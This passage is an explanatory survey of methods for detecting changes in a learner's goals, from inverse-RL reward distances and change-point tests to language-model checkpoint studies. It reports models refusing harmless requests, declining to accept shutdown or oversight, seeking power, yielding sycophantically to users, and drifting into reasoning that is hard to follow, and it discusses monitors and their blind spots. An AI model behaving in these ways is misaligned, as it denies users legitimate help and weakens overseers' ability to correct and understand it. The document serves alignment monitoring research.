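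The bound for copying the learner's previous action loosens by at most 1 for each switch in the reward. But it still compares the observer with the best fixed action, which may be a poor standard when rewards change. If the reward alternated at every step and the learner followed it perfectly, an observer who copied the learner's previous action would be wrong every time after the first guess.

The assumption fails for the Boltzmann learner if its estimates follow the switch. Their total distance from any constant reward is then at least T/2, so they cannot converge on one. Counting all the actions would then blend the two goals.

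The observer could instead assume that the learner keeps up with the best action at each moment. This would rule out the robot that ignored the switch, but the observer would also be assuming that the learner's goal follows the training reward, which is part of what they want to find out.

### Improvement under random rewards

A score can also rise when the training reward has nothing to do with the task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on arithmetic word problems and rewarded each answer at random. They prove that such a reward carries no information about which answers are correct. Every policy has the same expected reward, so the model could not improve by learning to get more reward.

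One checkpoint initially solved 13.5% of the problems. After 500 training steps, its accuracy had risen by an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. This was the largest average gain among 12 checkpoints from the same phase of training. Only three of the 12 gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. A checkpoint from just before this phase gained 4.3 points on average with random rewards, but 79.5 with rewards for correct answers.

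The effect depends on what the model can already do. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When both trained on answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When both trained on answers from the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9.

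In another test, researchers replaced the problems with random strings of text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They suggest that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes strengthen by chance. The model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably, and the mechanism is still disputed.

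An observer who applied time-based ranking to one of the successful runs could easily infer a reward for correct answers. That reward might predict what the model does by the end, but it was not the training reward. The rising score also would not show that the model had acquired a new goal, since the model may only have become better at a task the prompt had already set.

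## Detecting a change of goal from behaviour

Goal drift is a change in a learner's goal rather than its skill. Several procedures can help an observer look for it, though researchers designed most of them for other purposes, such as grading inferred rewards or helping an agent notice that its surroundings have changed. The procedures need different kinds of data, and all of them can raise false alarms or miss a real change.

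### Comparing the rewards behind successive updates

Using the theorem of Jacq and colleagues, an observer can infer a reward from any two consecutive policies, and so a series of rewards from a record of many updates. If the learner's goal changes abruptly, the inferred reward should too. The observer can't detect this by subtracting one reward from the next, because each contains its own shaping term and may have its own scale. A *reward distance* removes these differences before comparing the rewards.

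Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It begins by replacing each reward R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average E is over an action A and states S and S′, all drawn independently. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 1. This lowers both the reward for the move from s to s′ and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes any constant.

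EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen collection of moves, and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The earlier example had two robots with identical scores, one with growing skill and the other with a falling weight on B. Suppose the observer also has recordings of choices between an item and an empty square, and gives equal weight to A, B and nothing. For the robot with growing skill, the inferred value of an A rises from 1 to 3 between the middle and the end of training, while that of a B stays at 0. The distance between these two stages is 0 because only the scale has changed. For the other robot, the distance is 0.17 from the beginning to the middle and 0.35 from the middle to the end.

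Ignoring scale doesn't remove every effect of learning. At the start, the first robot chooses at random, so its inferred reward is zero and its correlation with any other reward is undefined. In real data, noise would determine the distance at that point. A learner may also find out about As before Bs. If its inferred values go from 1 and 0.2 to 1 and 0.5 as it learns about Bs, the distance is 0.17, the same as for the first change of goal above.

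EPIC also fails to remove all the shaping that the theorem leaves behind. That shaping depends on the average potential of the possible next states, whereas EPIC cancels shaping that depends on the actual next state. The distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed can deal with both. One version picks any policy π, calculates its value V under each reward, and uses

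c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ now follows the environment's transition rule. After rescaling, two rewards have the same standard version exactly when they rank all policies alike in that environment. The observer needs to know the transition rule, but the theorem of Jacq and colleagues requires this anyway.

Poor coverage can also make EPIC distances misleading. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates rewards outside the data used to fit them, where they are inaccurate. Because EPIC draws states independently, it may compare rewards for impossible moves, such as the robot crossing the whole room in one step. Two inferred rewards could therefore agree everywhere the learner went and still be far apart by this measure.

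Estimation noise grows as the learner improves, because bad actions become rare. If the learner visits a state 1,000 times, the standard error of the logarithm of an action's probability is about 0.06 for a 20% action and 0.3 for a 1% action. Comparing only neighbouring updates can also miss gradual drift, because many steps too small to notice can add up to a large change. The observer should therefore compare each reward with an early reference as well as the previous one.

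### One fit against two

An observer can use the pooled least-squares estimate to test for a change more formally. The observer fits one set of weights to the whole record, then fits separate sets before and after the suspected change, and checks whether the fit improves by more than would be expected by chance.

In the earlier example, the robot's goal was (1, 0) for ten updates and (0, 1) for the next ten. Each update changes two parameters, so there are 40 numbers to fit. Without noise, the pooled fit left a residual of 16. Noise with a variance of 0.25 raises the expected residual by 0.25 for each number, less 0.25 for each fitted weight. The pooled fit has two weights, so its expected residual is 16 + 0.25 × 38 = 25.5. The split fit has four weights and no error apart from the noise, so its expected residual is 0.25 × 36 = 9.

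The F statistic divides the improvement per extra weight by the noise that remains:

F = ((25.5 − 9) / 2) / (9 / 36) = 33

If the goal had not changed, F would be about 1 and would exceed 3.3 only 5% of the time. The table gives F for this example and three variations, calculated from expected residuals. Real values would scatter around these.

| What happens halfway | F | Above 3.3? |
|---|---|---|
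| Nothing | 1.0 | No |
| The goal switches from A to B | 33 | Yes |
| The goal stays at A, but the learning rate halves | 5.0 | Yes |
| The goal switches, but the gradient is much smaller | 2.6 | No |

The third row is a false alarm. An observer who assumes a constant learning rate mistakes the smaller steps for a weaker liking for As. Letting the overall scale differ between the two fits would prevent this, because only a change in the ratio between the weights would then count. In the last row, the robot has nearly mastered its first task, and raising a parameter by one unit brings in only 0.2 more items instead of 1. The updates then contain so little information that the test would often miss a complete switch of goal.

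The test also fails when the early rooms contain only As and the later ones only Bs. Each half of the record then determines only one weight, and a single fit can set both, so fitting the halves separately cannot improve on it.

The threshold of 3.3 applies only if the observer chose the moment of the suspected change before looking at the data, for example from a training schedule. Otherwise the observer has to try all 19 ways of splitting the 20 updates and keep the largest F. If the 19 tests were independent, at least one would exceed 3.3 in 62% of records with no change. The true figure is lower because the tests share most of their data, but it is still well above 5%. Dividing the 5% among the 19 tests raises the threshold to about 7.0, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% but is stricter than necessary. A better option is to simulate many records from the single fitted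 reward, find the largest F in each, and use the value that only 5% of them exceed.

This version of the test assumes the learner follows its gradient. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, search for a change point without assuming a learning rule, using revealed preference, an idea from economics. Suppose someone buys X when Y would have cost less, and later buys Y when X would have cost less. No fixed taste can explain both purchases. More generally, a record of choices made under different prices is consistent with a fixed taste if it contains no such cycle of any length.

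For each possible change point, Aprem and Krishnamurthy calculate the smallest adjustment that would make all the choices consistent with one taste before that moment and a modified taste after it. They then choose the moment that needs the least adjustment. The modification can only make items more attractive, by a fixed amount per unit. In simulations with two goods, their method did about as well as a standard method that was given the agent's tastes before and after the change.

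They also applied it to a 2005 game run by Yahoo in which players traded shares in rival technologies. They treated the number of searches for each technology as its price and the average share price as the players' response. A single taste explained trading in wireless technologies from April 1 to April 17, but not from April 1 to April 29. The estimated change point was April 18, which matches Intel's announcement of a chip for WiMAX, one of the two technologies. The match is suggestive, but it is only one event, found after looking at the data.

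The method doesn't require observing rewards, which suits an IRL observer, but it assumes that the agent chooses the best bundle it can afford, apart from random measurement noise. A novice who buys the wrong thing and then learns to choose better would also produce cycles, so the test could misclassify learning as a change of taste.

### Short windows and running scores

An observer working in real time has to detect a change of goal before the record is complete. *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for a robot that has to predict what its human teammate wants. The robot assigns a probability to each possible set of reward weights. It runs IRL on a short window of recent behaviour, updates the probabilities, and flags a change of intent when they differ sharply from the previous ones. The method allows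 for gradual drift as well as sudden switches. In a simulated environment, it tracked the changing weights, identified changes of intent, and helped the robot improve the team's performance. The human's skill was not the main difficulty there, but with a learner, a shift in the probabilities could also come from better play.

Longer windows reduce noise but delay detection. Suppose that a robot takes As over Bs 73% of the time, and that a change of goal lowers this to 27%. With windows of 10 choices, the difference between two neighbouring windows has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points even if nothing changes, so the drop of 46 points is only 2.3 standard deviations. An observer who reports a change at two standard deviations will get a false alarm in about one comparison in 20. With a threshold of three, the observer will rarely get false alarms but will miss this change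 about three times in four. With windows of 100 choices, the drop is more than seven standard deviations, but the observer may detect it 100 choices late, and a window that spans the change will mix choices made under both goals.

A running score called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, avoids choosing a window. After each observation, it adds the logarithm of how much more probable the observation was under the new behaviour than under the old:

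W = max(0, previous W + ln(p_new / p_old))

Before a change, the score keeps falling back to zero, and afterwards it tends to climb. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, use a version of it to help an agent notice that its environment has changed. They cite classical results on the delay. If the observer tolerates an average of one false alarm every 1/α steps, the alarm should sound when W exceeds |ln α|, and for small α the worst-case average delay is approximately

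|ln α| / KL(new ‖ old)

where KL again measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. For the robot that goes from 73% to 27%, KL is 0.46 per choice. Accepting one false alarm per 1,000 choices gives a delay of about 15 choices. Accepting one per million only doubles it.

Alegre and colleagues calculate these probabilities for next states and rewards. An IRL observer doesn't see rewards, but could use the probabilities of the learner's actions instead. The observer would then have to specify how the learner acts under the old goal and the new one. A training schedule can suggest both goals, but if the learner gets better at pursuing the old goal, its behaviour may fit neither description.

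### Tracking a moving reward

Rather than test for a change, the observer can keep a running estimate that follows the reward. The simplest tracker moves a constant fraction μ of the way towards each new estimate:

new value = old value + μ × (latest estimate − old value)

With μ = 0.1, the tracker takes about 22 updates to cover 90% of a sudden jump. Once it has settled, its noise is 23% of the noise in a single estimate, if the errors are independent. With μ = 0.5, it takes only four updates, but the noise rises to 58%.

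*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the same principle to a whole reward function, using Krishnamurthy and Yin's random-walk method with a constant step size μ. As before, the method can follow a reward that jumps at unknown times, unless the reward jumps so often that the method can recover only its average.

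These results describe the limit as μ approaches zero. They don't establish how many updates it takes for a particular change to show up, or how large a movement should count as a change. Krishnamurthy also leaves for later the case of an observer who sees gradients from several rewards without knowing which reward produced each gradient. This would happen if an engineer combined repeated training runs whose goals switched at different times.

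### When the rewards are on record

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test for records that contain rewards as well as states and actions. For each candidate change point, they estimate the value of acting optimally, Q(s, a), from the data before it and again from the data after it. They measure the gap between the two estimates, giving less weight to points near either end of the record, where one side has little data, and excluding those at the very ends. The test statistic is the largest weighted gap.

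To find how large a gap chance alone would produce, the test recalculates the gap many times with random noise in place of real differences. This procedure, a form of bootstrap, automatically accounts for the search over many moments. The test can detect gradual changes as well as sudden ones. The most recent change can be located by applying the test to longer and longer stretches of data, working backwards from the present, until it finds a difference.

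One test of this method used data from the Intern Health Study, which sends medical interns messages that encourage them to move. The reward is the number of steps an intern takes, and a message that helps at first may become a nuisance later. For some medical specialties, choosing messages using data since the latest change increased steps by an average of about 100 per day.

The test is useful for observing a learner because it allows the policy that produced the data to change over time, so a learner that merely improves should not trigger it, as long as the record covers enough different actions. But an IRL observer wants to know whether the learner's goal has changed. The test detects a change in the recorded rewards or in how the environment responds to actions, and it cannot distinguish between the two. It should therefore detect a switch in the training reward even if the learner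 goes on pursuing its old goal, and miss a change in the learner's goal if the training reward and the environment stay the same.

An observer without the reward data could use inferred rewards instead, but the bootstrap would not account for errors in the inference. The test is more useful to an engineer who has training logs but no reliable record of the schedule. The engineer could use it to find when the training reward or the environment changed, then examine the learner's checkpoints from before and after the change.

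### Offering the old and new goals together

An observer who can run the learner can test for a change of goal more directly, by putting checkpoints in situations where the best action under the old goal differs from the best action under the new one. Suppose the item-collecting robot chooses with β = 3. Under its old goal, an A is worth 1 and a B is worth 0, and the observer suspects a new goal under which an A is worth 0.9 and a B is worth 1.9.

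| Choice offered | Takes the A under the old goal | Takes the A under the new goal | Average evidence per choice (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or an empty square | 95.3% | 93.7% | 0.0024 |
| A or B | 95.3% | 4.7% | 2.7 |

If ordinary training offers only As and empty squares, the two goals lead to almost the same behaviour. One choice between an A and a B provides as much evidence, on average, as about 1,100 ordinary choices. If the robot takes the B, this multiplies the odds of the new goal over the old one by 20. If an observer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 choices, detecting the change would take about 2,800 ordinary choices but only about three choices between an A and a B, by the CUSUM formula. If the new goal valued an A at exactly 1, no number of ordinary choices would reveal it.

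A learner's ranking of its other options can also change unnoticed while its favourite is available. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that should prefer A to B and B to C, but has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It correctly goes to A when A is available, but without A it goes to C, the worst option. An observer should therefore test the learner with its favourite removed, as well as with the old and new goal objects side by side.

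The maze experiments by Brown and Young are the most thorough example of this kind of test, with 27,600 test episodes for each agent. An observer with a particular suspicion needs far fewer. For example, two of the agents described earlier finished their training on red crosses, but only one of them had begun with red diamonds. Ten choices for each agent between a cross and a diamond of the same colour would usually be enough to tell them apart.

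The choice of test objects also matters. If an agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses prefers a red cross to a blue diamond, the preference could be for the colour or the shape. Offering it a choice between a red diamond and a blue cross separates the two.

To find out when a goal changed, the engineer can run the same test on saved checkpoints. If the goal changed only once, the engineer can test the first and last checkpoints, then the middle one, and keep halving the interval that contains the change. With 65 checkpoints, six tests after the first two place the change between two neighbouring checkpoints. This method could miss a goal that changed and then changed back.

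An unfamiliar test can confuse a learner, as new inputs may have confused the box-stacking arm, so the test mazes should differ from the training mazes only in the objects they contain. It also helps to record when the learner reaches neither object, as Brown and Young did, and to check whether it can still go directly to each object when the other is absent. An agent that goes straight to a blue diamond when no other object is present has the skill to reach it, so passing it by for a red cross is better evidence of a preference.

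### False alarms and control runs

**Exploration.** Many learners deliberately act at random some of the time, and how often they do so may change during training. Suppose a robot would otherwise take the A 95% of the time but acts at random in 40% of trials. It then takes the A in 77% of trials, and its log-odds of taking it fall from 2.9 to 1.2. A method that assumes a constant β would infer a weaker preference for As. Running a frozen checkpoint with the extra randomness switched off prevents this mistake.

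Comparing ratios of weights removes the effect of growing skill only if the learner improves equally at getting everything it values. If it improves unevenly, tests with a single object help, because the observer can compare how efficiently the learner reaches each object with how often it chooses that object over the other.

**Changed dynamics.** If a new wall lengthens the route to an A, the robot may start taking a nearby B instead. Its goal has not changed, but a method that ignores the wall would wrongly detect a change. Testing the early and late checkpoints in the same environment, with the same starting positions and distances, avoids this error.

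An engineer can also estimate the false-alarm rate directly with *control runs*, which use the same kind of learner, sequence of environments and exploration schedule but keep the training reward constant. The engineer applies the chosen detection method to every run and records the largest value it gives for each. With 19 control runs, the run under investigation would have only a 5% chance of exceeding them all if the reward schedule had no effect. Each control run needs a different random seed so that the engineer can see how much learners vary. A single run is enough to measure what a particular agent prefers, but the engineer has to compare agents to attribute that preference to the reward schedule.

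A control run that keeps the old reward throughout training shows what would have happened without the switch. A control run that uses the new reward throughout shows what the learner would want if it had never been trained on the old one. If the learner under investigation chooses the old goal objects more often than this second control does, its earlier training has probably left a lasting preference.

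A learner's goal can change while its training reward stays constant, as the tree-chopping agent's did, so an alarm in a control run may be correct. Control runs therefore show whether the reward schedule made a difference, but the engineer still has to offer the learner conflicting choices to find out whether its goal changed.

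## Measuring changes of values across language model checkpoints

A language model is a learner whose training objective changes from stage to stage. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. Developers then usually train it on comparisons between answers, with a method such as DPO or PPO, or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. Some developers publish checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can ask each one the same questions and see which stage changed the answers.

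### Stated opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models express during post-training, the stages of training after pretraining. They started with 8,100 prompts written by people from 75 countries, kept those that call for a judgement and not just a fact, and turned statements into questions. The resulting test, V-PRISM, has 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration.

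The model answers each question five times. Another language model, GPT-4o, estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. Averaging these probabilities over all answers on topic T gives three numbers, v(T), which add up to one. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's scoring 92% of the time.

For each stance s, Bhatia and colleagues then calculate two quantities:

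drift magnitude = v(T)ₛ at the end of a stage − v(T)ₛ at the start

drift time = steps until v(T)ₛ comes within the margin of error of its peak or low point / all steps in the stage

If support rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over 1,000 steps and is close to its peak by step 200, the magnitude is 0.2 (0.5 − 0.3) and the drift time is 0.2 (200/1,000). A short drift time means the change came early, whatever its size.

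The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two popular datasets usually used to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat contains real chatbot conversations, and 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant answers are supportive. The models took on these leanings quickly. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama's answers by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but the supportive share by 0.15.

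The next stage was preference training with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference copy of the starting model. After training on one standard dataset, support on immigration rose by 0.02 to 0.18, depending on the method, and support on climate change rose by as much as 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift from preference training as minimal or absent, but their figures are less uniform than that.

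The researchers suspected that the preference data limited the drift, because the better and worse answers in these datasets mostly differ in style. To test this, they generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers counted as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answers counted as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening this penalty allowed more drift. Preference training can therefore change a model's stated values, but the effect depends on the method and on whether the answers differ in what they recommend.

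Researchers at Google DeepMind saw a similar pattern in much larger models. They applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of refusals, cheating on a programming task and other safety-related behaviour, these models scored much like the released versions, which had been through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns that this result may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

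Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily later training can undo an opinion. They chose 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different mixture of Democratic and Republican answers. Counting only answers that matched either majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99% across the models. A second round of SFT could bring all 11 back to an even split, with a mixture that was 40% to 60% Democratic. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, could not restore an even split in some of the models with any mixture.

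Models with the same final leaning also differed in how stable that leaning was. The table shows how many of the Democratic-leaning models' answers switched to the Republican majority's answer under three kinds of pressure.

| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt tells the model to switch | Researchers scale down the last stage's changes to the weights | Further training on Republican answers |
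|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models that began as Republican were the hardest to sway with a prompt, but they reverted most readily when the researchers altered the weights. Reversion is unsurprising because shrinking the last update moves a model back towards its earlier state, but the final score did not indicate it. Brown and Young's small agents also kept traces of an earlier goal that did not show in their behaviour in the last stage.

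Models give opinions like these when asked directly, and the opinions might not guide anything else they do. A model that supports climate action when asked might still ignore emissions when it plans someone's holiday.

### Dispositions, with a margin of error

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured changes in dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as accepting shutdown or declining unneeded power. Thirty questions test whether a model turns down resources, access or influence beyond what its task requires, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The model is also given 35 harmful requests. A separate language model classifies the replies, and drift is the change between checkpoints in the percentage labelled as aligned.

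To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. In each version, Kaplan replaced a different share of the correct answers, from 0% to 100%, with subtly harmful ones. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so comparing each version with the 0% version isolates the effect of the harmful content.

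Every version answered all the questions twice. The model didn't change between the two runs, so any measured difference between them is noise. This noise was typically about 3 percentage points on the self-interest questions. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' replies and little from the classifier, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better classifier would.

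From the noise, Kaplan calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For at least 80% of results to reach that threshold, the true drift must be at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84). On self-interest, this minimum was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, because nearly all its replies were aligned, so they varied little. The minimum was between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning switched off. Halving the minimum would take four times as many questions.

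An overall score alone would have hidden the declines in two categories. In a preliminary run with seven categories of question, training on only harmful advice lowered the overall aligned rate by 2.6 points, with a confidence interval for the change from −8.2 to +2.4. The rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on accepting oversight, although the second fall was borderline. If the other five categories had stayed the same and all seven had equal weight, these two falls would have lowered the average by only about 5 points, which is within the interval. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two categories so that they would not be judged on the same data used to select them. On the new self-interest questions, the aligned rate fell by 12 points.

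That figure is for Qwen with reasoning switched on. The next table shows how much the setting matters.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Qwen has the same weights in both columns. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) cut the drift at 75% from 21 points to 5. Kaplan concludes that harmful training had changed the model's disposition and that reasoning mostly kept the change out of its answers.

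After training on only harmful advice, Qwen gave the aligned answer 45% of the time without reasoning and 85% of the time with it. This difference is hard to explain by treating reasoning as extra skill, which the Boltzmann model represents by a higher β. In a single repeated choice between two options, raising β makes an agent choose its less favoured option less often, so 45% could fall but not rise to 85%. These rates are averages over many questions, which leaves some room for other explanations. But an observer who inferred a reward from Qwen's replies in one setting would poorly predict its replies in the other.

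Averages can also hide changes to the set of questions a model answers differently. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages of open models. Huang and Cai showed each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly already given. A user then either disagreed without offering new evidence or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

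In most lineages, this tendency to give in was present before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra chance of a changed verdict jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. But the tendency at that point was a poor predictor of which stories the released model would give in on, a pattern that mostly formed in post-training. For six released models, the researchers tried to predict this pattern from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts that change without pressure. Predictions from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98% of the remaining error. Predictions from the pretrained model removed at most 15%, and those from the best model on another training route with the same starting point removed at most 44%.

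In one story, about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in one model, and from 49% to 60% in another that started from the same pretrained weights. Comparing only the average tendency at two checkpoints could miss widespread differences like this in responses to individual stories.

### A reward inferred from before and after

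Of the methods here, only Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, produce an explicit reward function. They compare a model after preference training, π_E, with the baseline model from before it, π₀. They assume that training maximised a reward R minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the baseline. (This β is not the measure of reliability used earlier, though it has a related role.) The best policy under this objective gives answer τ to prompt x with probability

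π_E(τ | x) = π₀(τ | x) exp(R(x, τ)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives the reward:

R(x, τ)/β = ln(π_E(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x)) + ln Z(x)

An answer therefore has a high inferred reward if training made it much more likely. If a model gave long answers half the time before training and 73% of the time afterwards, the inferred reward is β higher for a long answer than for a short one. The term ln Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so we can infer from behaviour how the rewards of answers to the same prompt compare, but not those of answers to different prompts.

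Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of five, where the other four come from the baseline. The network gives each answer i a score Rᵢ, and the probability of choosing that answer is exp(Rᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all five scores, so Z(x) cancels out.

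The researchers tested the method on versions of Llama 2 7B trained with five different known rewards. The inferred and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and ranked two answers in the same order in 84% to 88% of cases. They also trained new copies of the baseline on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 chose the new models' answers over those of the original trained models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

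They then broke the inferred reward down into features and used a few hundred known examples of bad behaviour to identify those that rewarded padding, needless repetition and stock refusals. Penalising these features cut one model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. This is good evidence that the inferred reward captured something that influenced the model's behaviour.

But the reward describes what training changed, which may be only part of what the model favours. If a model already gave long answers 73% of the time before training and still does, the inferred reward for length is zero. With several stages, the logarithms add up:

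ln(π₂/π₀) = ln(π₂/π₁) + ln(π₁/π₀)

Comparing the model only before and after the last stage therefore leaves out everything it learned to favour earlier. An observer could add the rewards inferred for successive stages, if they are all in units of β, but would still have to choose a starting point.

The formula also gives a reward for any two models that can produce the same answers, regardless of the training between them. For the checkpoints that Mao and colleagues trained on random rewards, it would give correct answers a high reward wherever they had become more common, although the training rewards never favoured them. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Their fidelity tests compared the inferred reward with a known, fixed training reward, so they do not show what the method would infer if a model's goal had diverged from its training reward.

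### Traits inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for changes in its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which later papers describe as a way to monitor and predict shifts in a model's character during fine-tuning. The method prompts a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to show its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

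v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text strengthens the trait, which shows that the direction can affect behaviour.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished model. Of the later training stages, DPO most weakened the vectors' effect on malice and flattery, and the reinforcement learning that followed weakened it little further. So a model can represent a malicious character almost from the start of pretraining, but that doesn't mean it tends to behave like one. Later training can change that tendency while leaving the vector in place.

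Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used similar directions to follow models through fine-tuning. They chose seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation h had moved along each trait's direction d:

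drift along a trait = (h now − h before fine-tuning) · d

A statistical model used the seven numbers to predict how often each checkpoint would give misaligned answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On three datasets not used to fit it, the statistical model missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged the danger at or before the point where misaligned answers passed 6%.

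The individual readings are harder to interpret. In two of the four models, training on ordinary maths problems moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Kaplan used the same code on Qwen and found that training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading, even though the model behaved no worse. Training on harmful answers added a further shift only about half as large. A shift along a direction named "power-seeking" is therefore weak evidence of a desire for power unless a matched control run on harmless data shows a smaller shift.

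*The Value Axis* (2026) comes closer to measuring preference. It describes a direction in activation space that tracks whether a model is on course to succeed at a task. The researchers used DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer a particular target word. The target word activated this direction more strongly than the alternatives in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36% afterwards. Training raised the target word's internal value on average, but another word still activated the direction most strongly in most trials.

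Internal changes may not have a clear change point either. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the overlap between a model's active features and those of its starting model fell smoothly from 100% to 72% over training.

### Changes that earn no reward

Some drift has no connection with what training rewards. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that write out their reasoning and earn a reward only if the final answer is correct. For prompt x, reasoning z and correct answer y, the expected reward is

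Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts. If two ways of putting the reasoning lead to the correct answer equally often, the model can switch from one to the other without gaining or losing anything. Sullivan and Koller measure drift by the KL divergence from human language, and prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on it. SFT does set one, because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed set of texts. They also prove that capping the drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, so some drift may be useful. That proof doesn't require the reasoning to change, since the drift can come entirely from the answers.

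Small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models were trained on school maths problems, with five random seeds for each training method. Three other language models then read parts of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from SFT. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. Copies of Llama and Gemma that differed only in their random seed also had more trouble following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after SFT. These copies had the same training reward, so differences in reward can't explain why their language diverged.

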